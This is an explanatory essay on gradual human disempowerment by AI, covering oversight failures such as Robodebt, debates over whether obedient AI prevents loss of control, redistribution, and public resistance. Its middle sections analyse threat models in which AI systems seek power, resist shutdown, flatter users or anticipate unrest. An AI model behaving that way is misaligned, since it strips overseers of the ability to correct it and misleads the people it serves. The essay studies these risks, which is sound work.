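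In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement. The appointment moved no formal authority from people to software, because the official decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running Diella. The system had started as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain documents through a government website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption.

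Diella's title is therefore poor evidence of how much it decides. A tender has many stages, and software that checks whether bidders have attached the right forms has far less influence than software that scores the bids. Even if a machine applied the scoring criteria perfectly, the people who write them could still favour a company.

Companies have changed less dramatically. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* describes an April 2026 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on more than 20 companies in four industry groups. In the AI applications the report covered, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less running processes by hand. The researchers found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required.

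These workers have not necessarily lost influence. Someone who used to operate one machine and now supervises ten may affect more of the factory's output than before. Or she may now just watch a screen and get blamed when the line stops. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what happens when supervisors disagree with the software, which a change in job duties does not show.

### Why a human approver may not supply control

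Governments have long responded to worries about automated decisions by requiring human approval. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded from earlier research that people mostly could not do what the policies expected of them, such as noticing when an algorithm was wrong. The policies could even do harm by making it easier for agencies to adopt flawed software and then blame the person who approved its output.

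Automation bias is part of the reason, and the way institutions organize review adds to it. A reviewer may have a daily target for closing cases, and she sees only one case at a time. An official who looked at a single Robodebt letter might have thought the recipient had forgotten to report some wages, because the pattern of errors appears only across many cases.

AI agents could make approval harder because they may ask for it many times during a single task. In an August 2026 position paper summarised by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that repeated requests may lead users to pay less attention and that long periods of automation may erode the skills supervisors need. The paper does not measure how quickly attention falls.

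The European Union's AI Act contains more detailed oversight rules than most of the policies Green examined. The rules cover systems for uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and decisions about public benefits. Developers must build these systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with enough training and authority. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

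Under the original Act, these duties were to start applying to most high-risk uses in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even with these duties in force, an organisation could formally comply and still have little oversight. The Act sets no minimum review time and does not require proof that overseers catch errors. It might not have covered Robodebt, since its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

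Green proposed instead that agencies have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also proposed remedies that do not depend on one attentive official. It recommended that people have a clear way to seek review, that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that the tribunal publish important first-level rulings, which would have made the 2017 rulings much harder to ignore.

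Sahoo doubts that such remedies would last, because audits need experts and someone has to maintain the procedures for challenging decisions. An institution that has already lost its trained staff may be unable to use these safeguards. This is a good reason to set up the safeguards early, but it does not show that they would fail.

### Signs of lost control and how they mislead

Several measurements could reveal weak control before a scandal does, but each of them is easy to misread.

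When reviewers rarely override the software, they may be careless or the software may be good. Planting errors in its output and seeing whether reviewers catch them helps to tell which. Frequent overrides aren't necessarily a sign of careful review either, since some reviewers overrule good advice.

A short **review time per decision** can be a sign of weakened human control, depending on the task. Twelve seconds is too short to read a loan application, but it may be enough to confirm that a form has a signature. Long review times are weak evidence of careful review, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else. Comparing times for difficult and easy files helps, because a reviewer who spends the same time on both probably isn't thinking much about either.

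**Successful appeals.** The success rate of appeals may not reflect how often decisions are wrong, because only some people appeal, and they may have unusually strong cases or unusually good lawyers. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reports that the tribunal set aside 960 welfare debt decisions out of 2,699 appeals in a year. Most of those decisions probably predated Robodebt, so the figure is weak evidence against it.

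There were also very few appeals for a scheme of this size. In late 2016, Robodebt was sending about as many notices each day as the tribunal received debt appeals in that whole year. Most people who get a false notice may just pay it. An agency could find out how many do by investigating a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody has challenged.

**Difficulty of reversal.** An institution that could return to human decisions only at enormous expense has less control than one that could do so in a week. The cost of compensating victims is a separate matter. Robodebt reportedly cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, though about A$1 billion of that seems to be false debts that it cancelled and had never collected. Stopping the scheme was fairly easy because officials could go back to asking for payslips. Another system might be cheap to repair but almost impossible to replace,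 for example if only one supplier understood the records.

**Ability to operate without the AI.** A hospital or tax office can test whether it can work without AI by switching the software off for a day. The drill may go well on a quiet day with plenty of warning even if the staff could not cope for a month. A failed drill can exaggerate the danger if the organisation could quickly switch to another company's software, although it would still depend on AI.

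### Two measures of agency and a proposed index

Most of these signs describe an institution's present condition. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish people's present influence from their chance of keeping or recovering it. They represent present influence as H_agency, which can change over time and ranges from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence).

The second quantity, Q_agency, is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of influence, given that a specified hazardous process is under way. They may avoid it by keeping their influence throughout or by losing it and regaining it. If Q_agency is 0.9, the chance of permanent loss is 10 per cent.

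Sienicki and Sienicki define current influence and the ability to recover it for humanity as a whole, but two imaginary benefits offices show why they can differ. In the first, software decides every claim, so staff have little influence today. They have a good chance of getting it back because the office keeps trained staff, published rules and an independent appeals body. In the second, staff have a lot of influence because they still decide every claim by hand, but the office is about to dismiss its trainers and sign a contract that gives a supplier sole control of its records. If these staff lose their influence, they might never recover it.

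During Robodebt, recipients had very little influence over their debts, but courts and inquiries later restored some of it. An assessment based only on their influence in 2017 would have been too pessimistic. The same courts and inquiries might be less effective in a future where they relied on AI themselves, so their past success does not determine the value of Q_agency.

Nobody can yet put reliable numbers on either quantity. Sienicki and Sienicki say that the scale from 0 to 1 is not calibrated. The scale also leaves open whose influence counts, so a country where a few company owners decided everything and one where all adults shared power could both have strong human influence in total. Q_agency also depends on which process an analyst considers and how far ahead they look.

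Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking things that are easier to count. EconoTimes lists these as AI's share of economic output, its role in major corporate decisions, how much cultural content it produces, and its use in policy and legal processes. The researchers do not settle what level of any of these should prompt action.

These measures show how widely institutions use AI, which is only loosely related to how much influence people have lost. Robodebt would hardly have registered on any of them. A court that used AI to translate documents for people who could not afford an interpreter would raise the score, although those people would gain influence. A proposed Gradual Disempowerment Index would face the same problem if it relied mainly on such measures. Its designers would also have to decide how much weight to give a fall in workers' bargaining power against a rise in successful appeals.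 If they published the separate measurements beside the total, readers who disagreed with the weights could choose their own.

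## Would AI systems that do what people ask prevent it?

An institution that depended on AI might still be under human control if the AI did what people asked. A bank's directors, for example, could ask their lending software whether they were losing control of the bank and, if so, tell it to act differently. Such AI is called intent-aligned, and the people it acts for are its principals. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their influence even with intent-aligned AI, but several critics think it does not explain how.

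### Why owners and officials might keep their power

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in a 2025 online debate with Kulveit and David Krueger, another of the paper's co-authors. He expects people to ask AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a country, and to choose something else if the answer is that everyone would lose control. He finds it very hard to believe that people would have wise and obedient AI advisers and never consult them.

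Greenblatt also thinks selfishness would stop shareholders, directors and ministers from giving up their power. They would not tell an AI system to pursue the organisation's mission even when it conflicted with their own wishes. They might let it make every business decision, but they would keep the right to replace it and to spend the profits. If humans did lose control of a few organisations, those organisations would hold only part of the world's resources, and the rest of the world could take them to court.

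Keeping everyone else alive would be cheap. Greenblatt estimates that feeding humanity would cost about 1 per cent of world output, and expects that share to fall as AI makes the world richer. Another participant objected that food is a low standard, and that living as comfortably as people do today would take roughly everything the world now produces. But if output grew a hundredfold, today's standard of living would take only about 1 per cent of it. Greenblatt doesn't think the typical person should find this reassuring, because it leaves most people dependent on the few who keep control.

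Tom Davidson makes a similar case in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power while truthful AI assistants were warning them about it. He can imagine ways for all humans to lose power despite well-aligned AI, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The estimate comes from what he calls very rough notes.

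### Whose instructions the AI would follow

Kulveit replied that Greenblatt overestimates how much power individuals have even today. A chief executive who wanted to put wages before profits would meet resistance from investors, lenders and her own deputies, and might soon lose her job. Kulveit thinks leaders largely serve their institutions in return for money and status, often without noticing. If AI systems work for the institution, they may serve its interests over those of the person nominally in charge.

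One of his examples is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from offices that collected customs for the Crown in the thirteenth century, when the king had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the money. The office still bears the king's title, but he now has hardly any say over what it collects or how the money is spent.

Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they obeyed the American president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would fight that. If they served the state in general, no one person would control them, and officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. But AI systems could also answer to several masters, as civil servants already do. A legislature makes the law, a minister directs civil servants' work within it, and a court can stop them. This arrangement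 would protect people only if those bodies used their powers, and in the Robodebt scandal they took more than four years to do so.

Good advice might not be enough either. Kulveit imagines asking an AI system whether people are losing control. The system says they are and that only sweeping government reform would help, but it won't explain how to achieve it because its overseers would treat this as an attempt to destabilise the state. The researcher Steven Byrnes adds that people often choose bad advisers, and that an obedient AI system may respect a user's wish not to have cherished beliefs questioned. A system that questioned them anyway might make its users wiser, but it would no longer simply be doing what they asked.

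Greenblatt's side can answer that not everyone has to take good advice. If one person in a hundred took it and the rest ignored it, human influence might shrink a great deal, but those who took it would keep theirs. For all of humanity to lose power, something would have to defeat even these careful people, and Krueger argued that competition could do this.

### Two teams, one with a human check

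In Krueger's model, two teams of people and AI systems compete. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. Whichever team is more powerful at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicts that Team A will win, but that its people will no longer be in power.

Krueger gave no growth rates, so suppose that A grows by 10 per cent a week and B, slowed by its human check, by 8 per cent. If they start equal, A is about 1.9 per cent larger than B after one week (1.10/1.08), about 2.6 times as large after 52 weeks ((1.10/1.08)⁵²), and about 6.7 times as large after 104 weeks.

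| All growth rates invented | 52 weeks | 104 weeks | 260 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's size as a multiple of B's | 2.6 | 6.7 | 118 |
| B's share of the total | 28% | 13% | 0.8% |
| B's share if it loses four weeks once, then keeps pace with A | 41% | 41% | 41% |

B's share shrinks from half to less than 1 per cent in five years. But B still grows to about 55 times its original size in the first year, so its people could be very rich. No real economy could grow at this rate for long, but a smaller gap between the two growth rates would have the same effect over a longer period. In this example, B suffers relative disempowerment but survives.

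Greenblatt therefore asked why both teams couldn't survive. Krueger's conclusion depends on his rule that the weaker team is eliminated, and the growth rates don't justify that rule. If A could destroy B once it was three times as large, B would last until week 60. If A had to be a hundred times as large, B would last until week 251, which gives it almost five years to find allies or agree on rules. Germany has more than a hundred times as many people as Luxembourg. It occupied Luxembourg in both world wars, but the two have since been at peace for decades. Whether the smaller side survives also depends on whether attack is easier than defence and on whether anyone enforces the peace.

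Greenblatt also doubts that a human check must slow a team down permanently. If B's AI is aligned, it can compete exactly as A's does, set aside a little to keep its people safe, and let them decide later how to use its gains. B might need a month to make sure its AI is aligned, but it could keep pace after that. In the last row of the table, which shows the effect of such a delay, B's share falls to 41 per cent and stays there, so A never becomes 1.5 times as large as B.

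Even a single delay can matter a lot if the winner takes everything. Greenblatt imagines two companies, with the careful one equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If it pauses for a month, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, a probability of 1/3. If the month's work has an even chance of making its AI safe, the probability that it wins with its people in control is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6, compared with almost 1/2 if alignment had needed no extra work. Greenblatt accepts that this would be bad, but he blames it on the failure to align AI.

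Krueger expects firms to keep facing a trade-off between safety and speed. They will always be able to gain some speed by testing a new system less thoroughly, and a system that has been safe so far may not be safe after its next upgrade. An obedient AI might offer to build a successor that has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned and would certainly win the market. Its owners might accept, even though people already knew how to build an aligned one.

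### Eight ways to lose control of AI that can be shut down

Even a large loss of influence might be temporary if people could switch the AI off. In a draft published in 2025, a researcher whose mentors included Duvenaud, Krueger and Kulveit asks how the loss could become permanent anyway. The draft assumes that engineers can build even very powerful AI systems that shut down when asked and don't try to prevent it. It describes eight pathways, which fall into three groups:

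| Group | Pathway | How people permanently lose control |
|---|---|---|
| The people in charge | Concentrated power | A few people hold the off-switches, and automated security forces protect them from everyone else |
| The people in charge | Voluntary handover | Principals give up the off-switch because they think using it would be wrong, or because they fear that someone else will misuse it |
| The AI's values | Unsafe systems | Someone builds a power-seeking system anyway, or systems that happen to get in the way of shutdown last longer and spread |
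| The AI's values | Law | Legislators give AI systems a right not to be shut down, and law-abiding AI enforces it |
| The AI's values | Culture | People and AI systems both come to accept ideas that favour AI control |
| The wider system | Cost | Society can no longer function without the AI, so nobody dares to switch it off |
| The wider system | Competition | Organisations that use their veto lose out to those that don't |
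| The wider system | Coordination | People never manage to agree to stop together |

Some of these pathways do not answer Greenblatt on their own. If a few people hold the off-switches, those people still have power, so humanity as a whole has not lost it. If someone builds a power-seeking system, that system isn't doing what people ask. A legal right can be repealed, though a constitution that forbids repeal would make this harder. According to the draft, the pathways would probably work together. For example, a small group might take control, become attached to its AI systems and then leave them in charge permanently.

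The pathways in the last group are the most relevant to obedient AI. The systems would shut down if anyone told them to, but nobody would think it worth giving the order. A country might keep an off-switch for the AI that runs its hospitals and food deliveries, but its leaders would know that thousands of people would die in the week after they used it.

### When using a veto costs too much

Whether a human veto is uncompetitive depends on how people use it. Suppose team B has no weekly check and instead shuts its AI down for one week a year, during which the team does not grow. After a year, team A would be only 10 per cent larger than B. A would need ten years to become 2.6 times as large, a lead it gained in one year when B had the weekly check. If B never used its veto, having it would barely slow B's growth.

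A veto can also make an organisation more competitive by protecting it from its own mistakes, which gives firms a strong reason to keep one. In August 2012 faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent out unwanted orders for about 45 minutes and lost the firm roughly $440 million. If someone had stopped the software after five minutes, the firm would have saved most of that money.

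Firms and states have much less reason to use a veto over their AI systems when it mainly benefits other people. If a mine's directors stopped its AI from polluting a river, the mine would bear the whole cost and the towns downstream would get most of the benefit. A government can solve this by making every mine stop polluting, but if mines abroad carry on, governments face the same problem with each other. The draft compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best when the others hold back and it doesn't. So the claim is plausible for vetoes that protect outsiders from firms or states that no common authority can restrain, and rather weak for other vetoes.

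Davidson thinks the leading countries and companies could reach an agreement. There are few of them, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish the others for cheating. AI could help them negotiate. But he also says talks might fail because one country's AI might have to inspect the code and training data of another's before relying on it, and the other country would refuse for fear of giving away secrets. Krueger's side adds that the parties could agree that cooperation would benefit them and still disagree about how to divide the gains.

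### What share ownership would protect

If AI did all the work, human wages would disappear and income would go to the owners of companies, land and computers. Davidson points out that these owners would be human by default, and that AI could invest their money for them. AI systems might earn wages, but companies could keep making copies of them until their pay barely covered the computing power they ran on, which would leave them little to save. If they earned more, governments could tax the excess.

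AI systems that follow every instruction could still come to control assets with their owners' consent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations run by AI and owned by people. It suggests that the owner of a successful corporation might offer its AI systems a salary, in the form of permission to use some of the corporation's assets for their own goals.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that he doubts ownership is enough, and gave the example of English aristocrats. Before the Industrial Revolution, they owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but they took little part in the huge new source of wealth that followed. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer.

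The history is less one-sided than that. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines, and other landowners grew rich on coal royalties and rents from expanding towns. Many estates got into serious trouble only in the 1870s, when cheap imported grain pushed down farm incomes. The aristocracy's political power also lasted until 1911, when the House of Lords lost its right to block most laws. So ownership preserved a good deal of the aristocrats' wealth for about a century, but not their share of power. They also had to judge new industries for themselves, whereas an owner with an excellent AI adviser might be less likely to miss a new one.

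Duvenaud makes a similar comparison with kings, who once had absolute power and became figureheads. A critic replied that English kings lost much of their power by force. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688 after an invasion. Later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to those who refused. On this reading, the decline of the monarchy resembles a violent takeover followed by a series of concessions.

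Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects people to live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy grows around them, though he admits that he has no decisive account of how they would lose their share of the wealth. He thinks the danger comes later, when land or energy becomes scarce again. A family keeping an acre for itself might then seem criminally wasteful, because the same resources could run millions of digital minds. The family could refuse to sell if the law still protected its title, but the people and systems enforcing that law might no longer see a reason to enforce it.

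*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) likewise accepts that humanity could live off its capital, but does not expect this to happen by default in a competitive AI economy. Kulveit draws on it to argue that owning a representative share of an economy changing so radically is difficult. Ordinary investors may also be unable to invest in the companies that matter most. In 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. But such rules exclude AI systems at least as strictly, so they mainly help some people get richer than others.

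Losing property would also be more serious than it is now. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but a person who lives entirely on dividends has nothing to fall back on if the state takes her shares or fails to protect them.

Most people have little capital to protect. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) puts the Gini coefficient for American ownership of public shares above 0.9, on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. For income before redistribution it is 0.42. Giving everyone equally good advice would not close the gap. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses the argument that if everyone's AI earned the same return on investments, existing shares of wealth would freeze. An heir a thousand times richer than a teacher would still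 be a thousand times richer after both fortunes had grown fiftyfold, and someone who started with nothing would still have nothing.

### Redistribution that lasts

Growiec and colleagues compare many policies by which governments could give people capital or income. They find that the most promising ones redistribute the returns on the computers and robots that AI needs, because in their model the owners of this equipment eventually receive nearly all income. A government could give everyone a stake in the equipment, which they call universal basic capital, or pay everyone a basic income that rises with the profits from capital. Taxes on capital would fund the basic income, since taxes on wages would raise less and less.

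These policies are harder for a country whose AI belongs to foreign companies. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within such a country is the same whether the profits go to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems. In both cases, the money doesn't reach its citizens unless the government finds a way to tax it.

Even a rich country would have to decide how much each person gets. Duvenaud told Wiblin that if everyone lived on payments from a fixed pot, one group's gain would be another's loss, and people would have a reason to argue that other ways of life deserved less support. He concedes that they could also campaign together for a larger pot. To avoid an annual fight, Davidson suggests that the state tax AI, give everyone money from the proceeds, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. Their incomes would then not depend on each year's budget. A later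 government could still repeal the law, but it would have to take something from nearly every voter at once.

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that inequality is not the only problem, because people would also lose the protection they get from being needed. Redistribution can replace lost wages much more easily than it can replace the bargaining power people had when they could withhold their work.

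### A personal AI representative

Greenblatt hopes that AI could restore some of that power by representing people's interests. A tenant's AI might read every planning proposal in her city, tell her which ones would raise her rent, and negotiate with the developers' AI systems. Few people can afford such a representative today, so AI could give ordinary citizens more influence than they have now.

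People would need access to capable systems. Wiblin reports that Duvenaud thinks governments are unlikely to let citizens have AI powerful enough to organise a coup or even an effective protest. In that case, a tenant with a weak assistant would be negotiating against a developer with a strong one.

Representatives would also have to tell people things they don't want to hear. Davidson tries to construct a case in which everyone loses influence even though alignment has been solved, and it depends largely on AI failing to do this. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies avoid selling systems that criticise the industry, and governments want systems that justify their policies, until nobody has an adviser who will warn them. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely. AI has to be truthful about anything its users can check,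 which may make it truthful about other things too, and companies could keep honest models for their own use.

Even honest and capable representatives might fail to solve problems that need everyone to cooperate. One of Kulveit's co-authors compares the situation to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some have human representatives who sincerely argue for them, and a few even own index funds. But most people in the city are busy with their own affairs, and the representatives can't earn as much as those who work only for themselves. The price of land keeps rising until the monkeys have to sell the forest, and then they run out of money for rent. The co-author was not certain this would happen to people. It would depend on whether such problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter together.

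But the monkeys don't own the city. If people owned most of the companies bidding for the land, their representatives would start from a much stronger position.

### Some people or most people

Greenblatt and Davidson argue mainly that *some* people would keep power. This is a good answer to the prediction that all of humanity will lose it, but it doesn't show that someone like a nurse who owns no shares would keep any. *How to Count AIs* proposes concentrating redistribution on people who lose their jobs to automation, and relying on politics to protect people from other kinds of disempowerment. Both redistribution and political protection depend on the people who still have power being willing to share it.

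*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a mathematical model of how resources are divided between humans and AI to work out when people end up at least as well off as they were before AI. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before. An AI that cares nothing for people will still give them resources in exchange for their help, as long as it gains more than it gives up. If it could produce 80 per cent as much without them, it would be willing to leave them up to 20 per cent of the resources, which is more than the tenth they need. If it could produce 95 per cent as much, it would leave them at most 5 per cent, and they would be worse off than before.

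People could still do well if they could threaten to destroy part of what the AI produces. In the same example, once the AI no longer needed people at all, they would have to be able to destroy more than 10 per cent of what it produces. Mohseni assumes that this gets harder as AI becomes more capable. Once they can no longer do that, people stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them.

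This supports Greenblatt's view that alignment can protect people who have no other leverage. It also supports part of Krueger's view. If AI systems that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only if someone reliably penalises misaligned systems for as long as the competition continues, for example by retiring them or refusing to buy them.

Mohseni also considers AI that has no goals of its own and serves its owners. The bargain is then between those owners and everyone else, and the same conditions apply. Even with a perfectly obedient AI, most people could remain as well off as before only if its owners still needed them, had something to fear from them, or cared what happened to them.

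## Would people notice and push back?

The owners of AI would have something to fear from other people only if those people noticed they were losing influence and organised to keep it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, says he thinks they might well do so, and that accounts of gradual disempowerment hardly consider this possibility.

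### Feedback that checks a trend

Jedlička argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk include positive feedback, which amplifies a change, but no negative feedback, which reduces it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. In both accounts, trouble in one part of society makes trouble elsewhere worse, while the people affected mostly do nothing to stop it. Another model he criticises, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025), explicitly assumes "no external disruptions" to AI progress apart from limited resources.

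The most obvious missing check is organised opposition. Jedlička points out that people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail if enough customers withdraw their money. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if the real cause was bad management. Many of the people whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than workers displaced in the past. But he also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies to form a bloc that defends AI, which could lead to a long conflict.

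Countries also differ. Jedlička thinks the European Union's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb job losses, while China's Communist Party can restrict AI and what people say about it. He therefore expects several paths rather than the "global and permanent" loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues predict. His argument is more convincing for the next few years than for the long run, because if countries that gave AI more control became much richer and stronger, the others would find it hard to stay different.

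Jedlička's psychological argument relies on reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. People may resist AI that watches them or tells them what to do, but only if they feel their freedom is threatened. A driver may be furious at a camera that fines her automatically but happy with software that chooses her insurance, although the software makes more decisions for her. Claude users gave unusually good ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their judgement. Jedlička accepts that feelings can also work in AI's favour. He describes an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and used them as a source of security while their mothers were away.

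### The social singularity

The "technological singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI starts to improve itself so quickly that nobody can predict what follows. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect that point to arrive. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI, so ordinary protests and slow regulation don't count.

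Predicting a singularity could help prevent it. Suppose voters believed that machines would run the country within five years and elected a parliament that banned AI from every public agency. The ban would change what happened next even if the voters were wrong about the five years.

The same point weakens Jedlička's criticism. Kulveit and colleagues describe where current incentives lead if nobody does enough about them, and they propose ways to resist. If the public read their warning and acted on it, Jedlička would be right about the public, but this wouldn't show that Kulveit and colleagues were wrong about the incentives. Their actual disagreement is over how likely people are to act effectively and in time.

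Jedlička concedes that some paths may still end in something like disempowerment, and that a failed revolt could strengthen whoever is in charge and delay change for decades. Gradual disempowerment could also proceed much as predicted for years before unrest suddenly interrupted it. He warns that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may have been lucky, and that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee unrest or even provoke it. His paper lists mechanisms but leaves the question of when each would decide the outcome to later research, though past and present cases of resistance give some idea.

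### Luddites and threshing machines

In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines they blamed for low pay and lost work. In Nottinghamshire, knitters attacked the frames of employers who paid less than the customary rate or made shoddy stockings. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked machines that did the same job. The government sent about 12,000 troops and made frame-breaking punishable by death.

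Some knitters won higher pay for a time, but the croppers lost. The historian E. P. Thompson reports that the number of machine-driven shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817, by which time about a third of the county's croppers had no work.

In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers in southern and eastern England destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. The courts had 19 people executed and sent nearly 500 to Australia. Jedlička says that the direct effect of such movements was often short-lived, but Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians he cites, concluded that threshing machines did not come back on the old scale. Farmers could manage without them because labour was cheap, and some had never much liked the machines.

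The riots may also have helped to pass the Great Reform Act of 1832. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places closer to the unrest were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The Act gave the vote to more men, but to hardly any farm labourers.

These machines took over physical work and made no decisions, so the riots offer little direct evidence about the transfer of decisions to AI. But they show that displaced people often fight back, and that resistance can succeed when employers don't lose much by giving in. They also fit the claim that rulers are safer when they need fewer people. In 1830 some Norfolk magistrates sympathized with the rioters and urged farmers to stop using the machines, which annoyed the government in London. An automated police force would not have responded this way unless someone had designed it to.

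### The Hollywood writers' agreement

The Writers Guild of America's 2023 strike is a closer comparison because it concerned AI and who has a say over creative work. Film and television writers feared that studios would have AI write first drafts and then pay people less to fix them. They stopped work for 148 days over this and other issues, mainly pay and staffing.

Under the agreement that ended the strike, AI cannot count as a writer, and a studio cannot use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios must tell writers if material they hand over came from AI, and cannot require writers to use AI. Writers may use it if the studio agrees. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on old scripts.

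The agreement slowed the transfer of decisions to AI, but only in one narrow area. It protected writers' role in scripts but left studios free to ask AI which films to make, whom to cast and where to advertise. It also gave writers some control over AI without banning it, which is a better model for most workplaces than smashing machines.

The writers won largely because the studios couldn't make new shows without them. In 2023, no AI system could write a whole season of television that people wanted to watch. The contract ran for only three years, so the union has to win its protection again in each new contract. If AI became good enough for studios to sit out a strike, the writers might still have the right to bargain but little leverage. Audiences could still help them by refusing to watch shows without human writers, and actors and directors could strike in sympathy.

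### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

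This is the sort of negative feedback that Jedlička describes, and it shows that voters can defeat some of the world's richest companies. But it did little to slow the transfer of decisions to AI. Someone can vote against a data centre and, that evening, ask a chatbot running on computers in another state for legal advice. A bank can let software rank loans without a data centre nearby. If enough places refused data centres, computing power might become scarce and expensive, which would slow AI everywhere. A month after the votes, it is too early to tell whether companies will build elsewhere.

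The croppers, the writers and the voters all resisted something visible that left them poorer or less comfortable. Many of the losses described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would be harder to see. Someone turned down by a bank may never learn that no person read her file, and if a ministry's software leaves an option off the list, nobody outside will know that it was possible. People can organise against such losses, as the victims of Robodebt eventually did, but usually only after a court case, a leak or a journalist shows them that they share a problem.

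### Could a victory in one place weaken people in another?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people would not necessarily notice and coordinate a response, because pressure on one part of society spreads to the others, as when business money and policy influence each other.

Defences against AI influence can also do harm. A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI by deciding which AI-made videos, songs and news they may see could use the same power to hide criticism of itself, making it harder for voters to remove a bad government. Giving citizens more direct power over the state would avoid this, but would leave the state more exposed to AI influence if AI already shaped what citizens wanted. Protest might not help either, since Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure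 on the government.

Their historical examples, such as tobacco lobbying, show that power in one area can buy power in another. They don't show that AI makes such purchases harder to reverse. Researchers could test this in several ways:

- They could follow the towns that voted against data centres. If state legislatures overruled them mainly where the industry spent heavily on politics, and voters failed to undo it, money would have defeated a local defence.
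- They could compare union contracts in jobs that AI can mostly do with contracts in jobs that it can't. Weaker terms in the first group, even where members were equally well organised, would suggest that workers were losing leverage.
- They could check whether governments that gain power over AI-made content later restrict political criticism more than similar governments without it.

If displaced workers, annoyed residents and worried parents joined forces and won stricter laws, that would count against the reply, because pressure in one area would have strengthened defences in another. Nobody has enough data yet to say whether this is more common than the reverse.

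### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies, and because they think people can and should stay in control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. They still consider it a major technology, comparable to electricity.

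Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into a product, people start to use the product, and finally organisations and laws change to make good use of it. Each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital could install a diagnostic program in an afternoon but might need years to change its training, insurance and division of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades. They also expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI.

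Five months later, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) distinguished between having access to an AI feature and using it, in response to claims that AI was already spreading at record speed. Almost a year after ChatGPT offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but many of the uses were routine, such as transcribing notes, and only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

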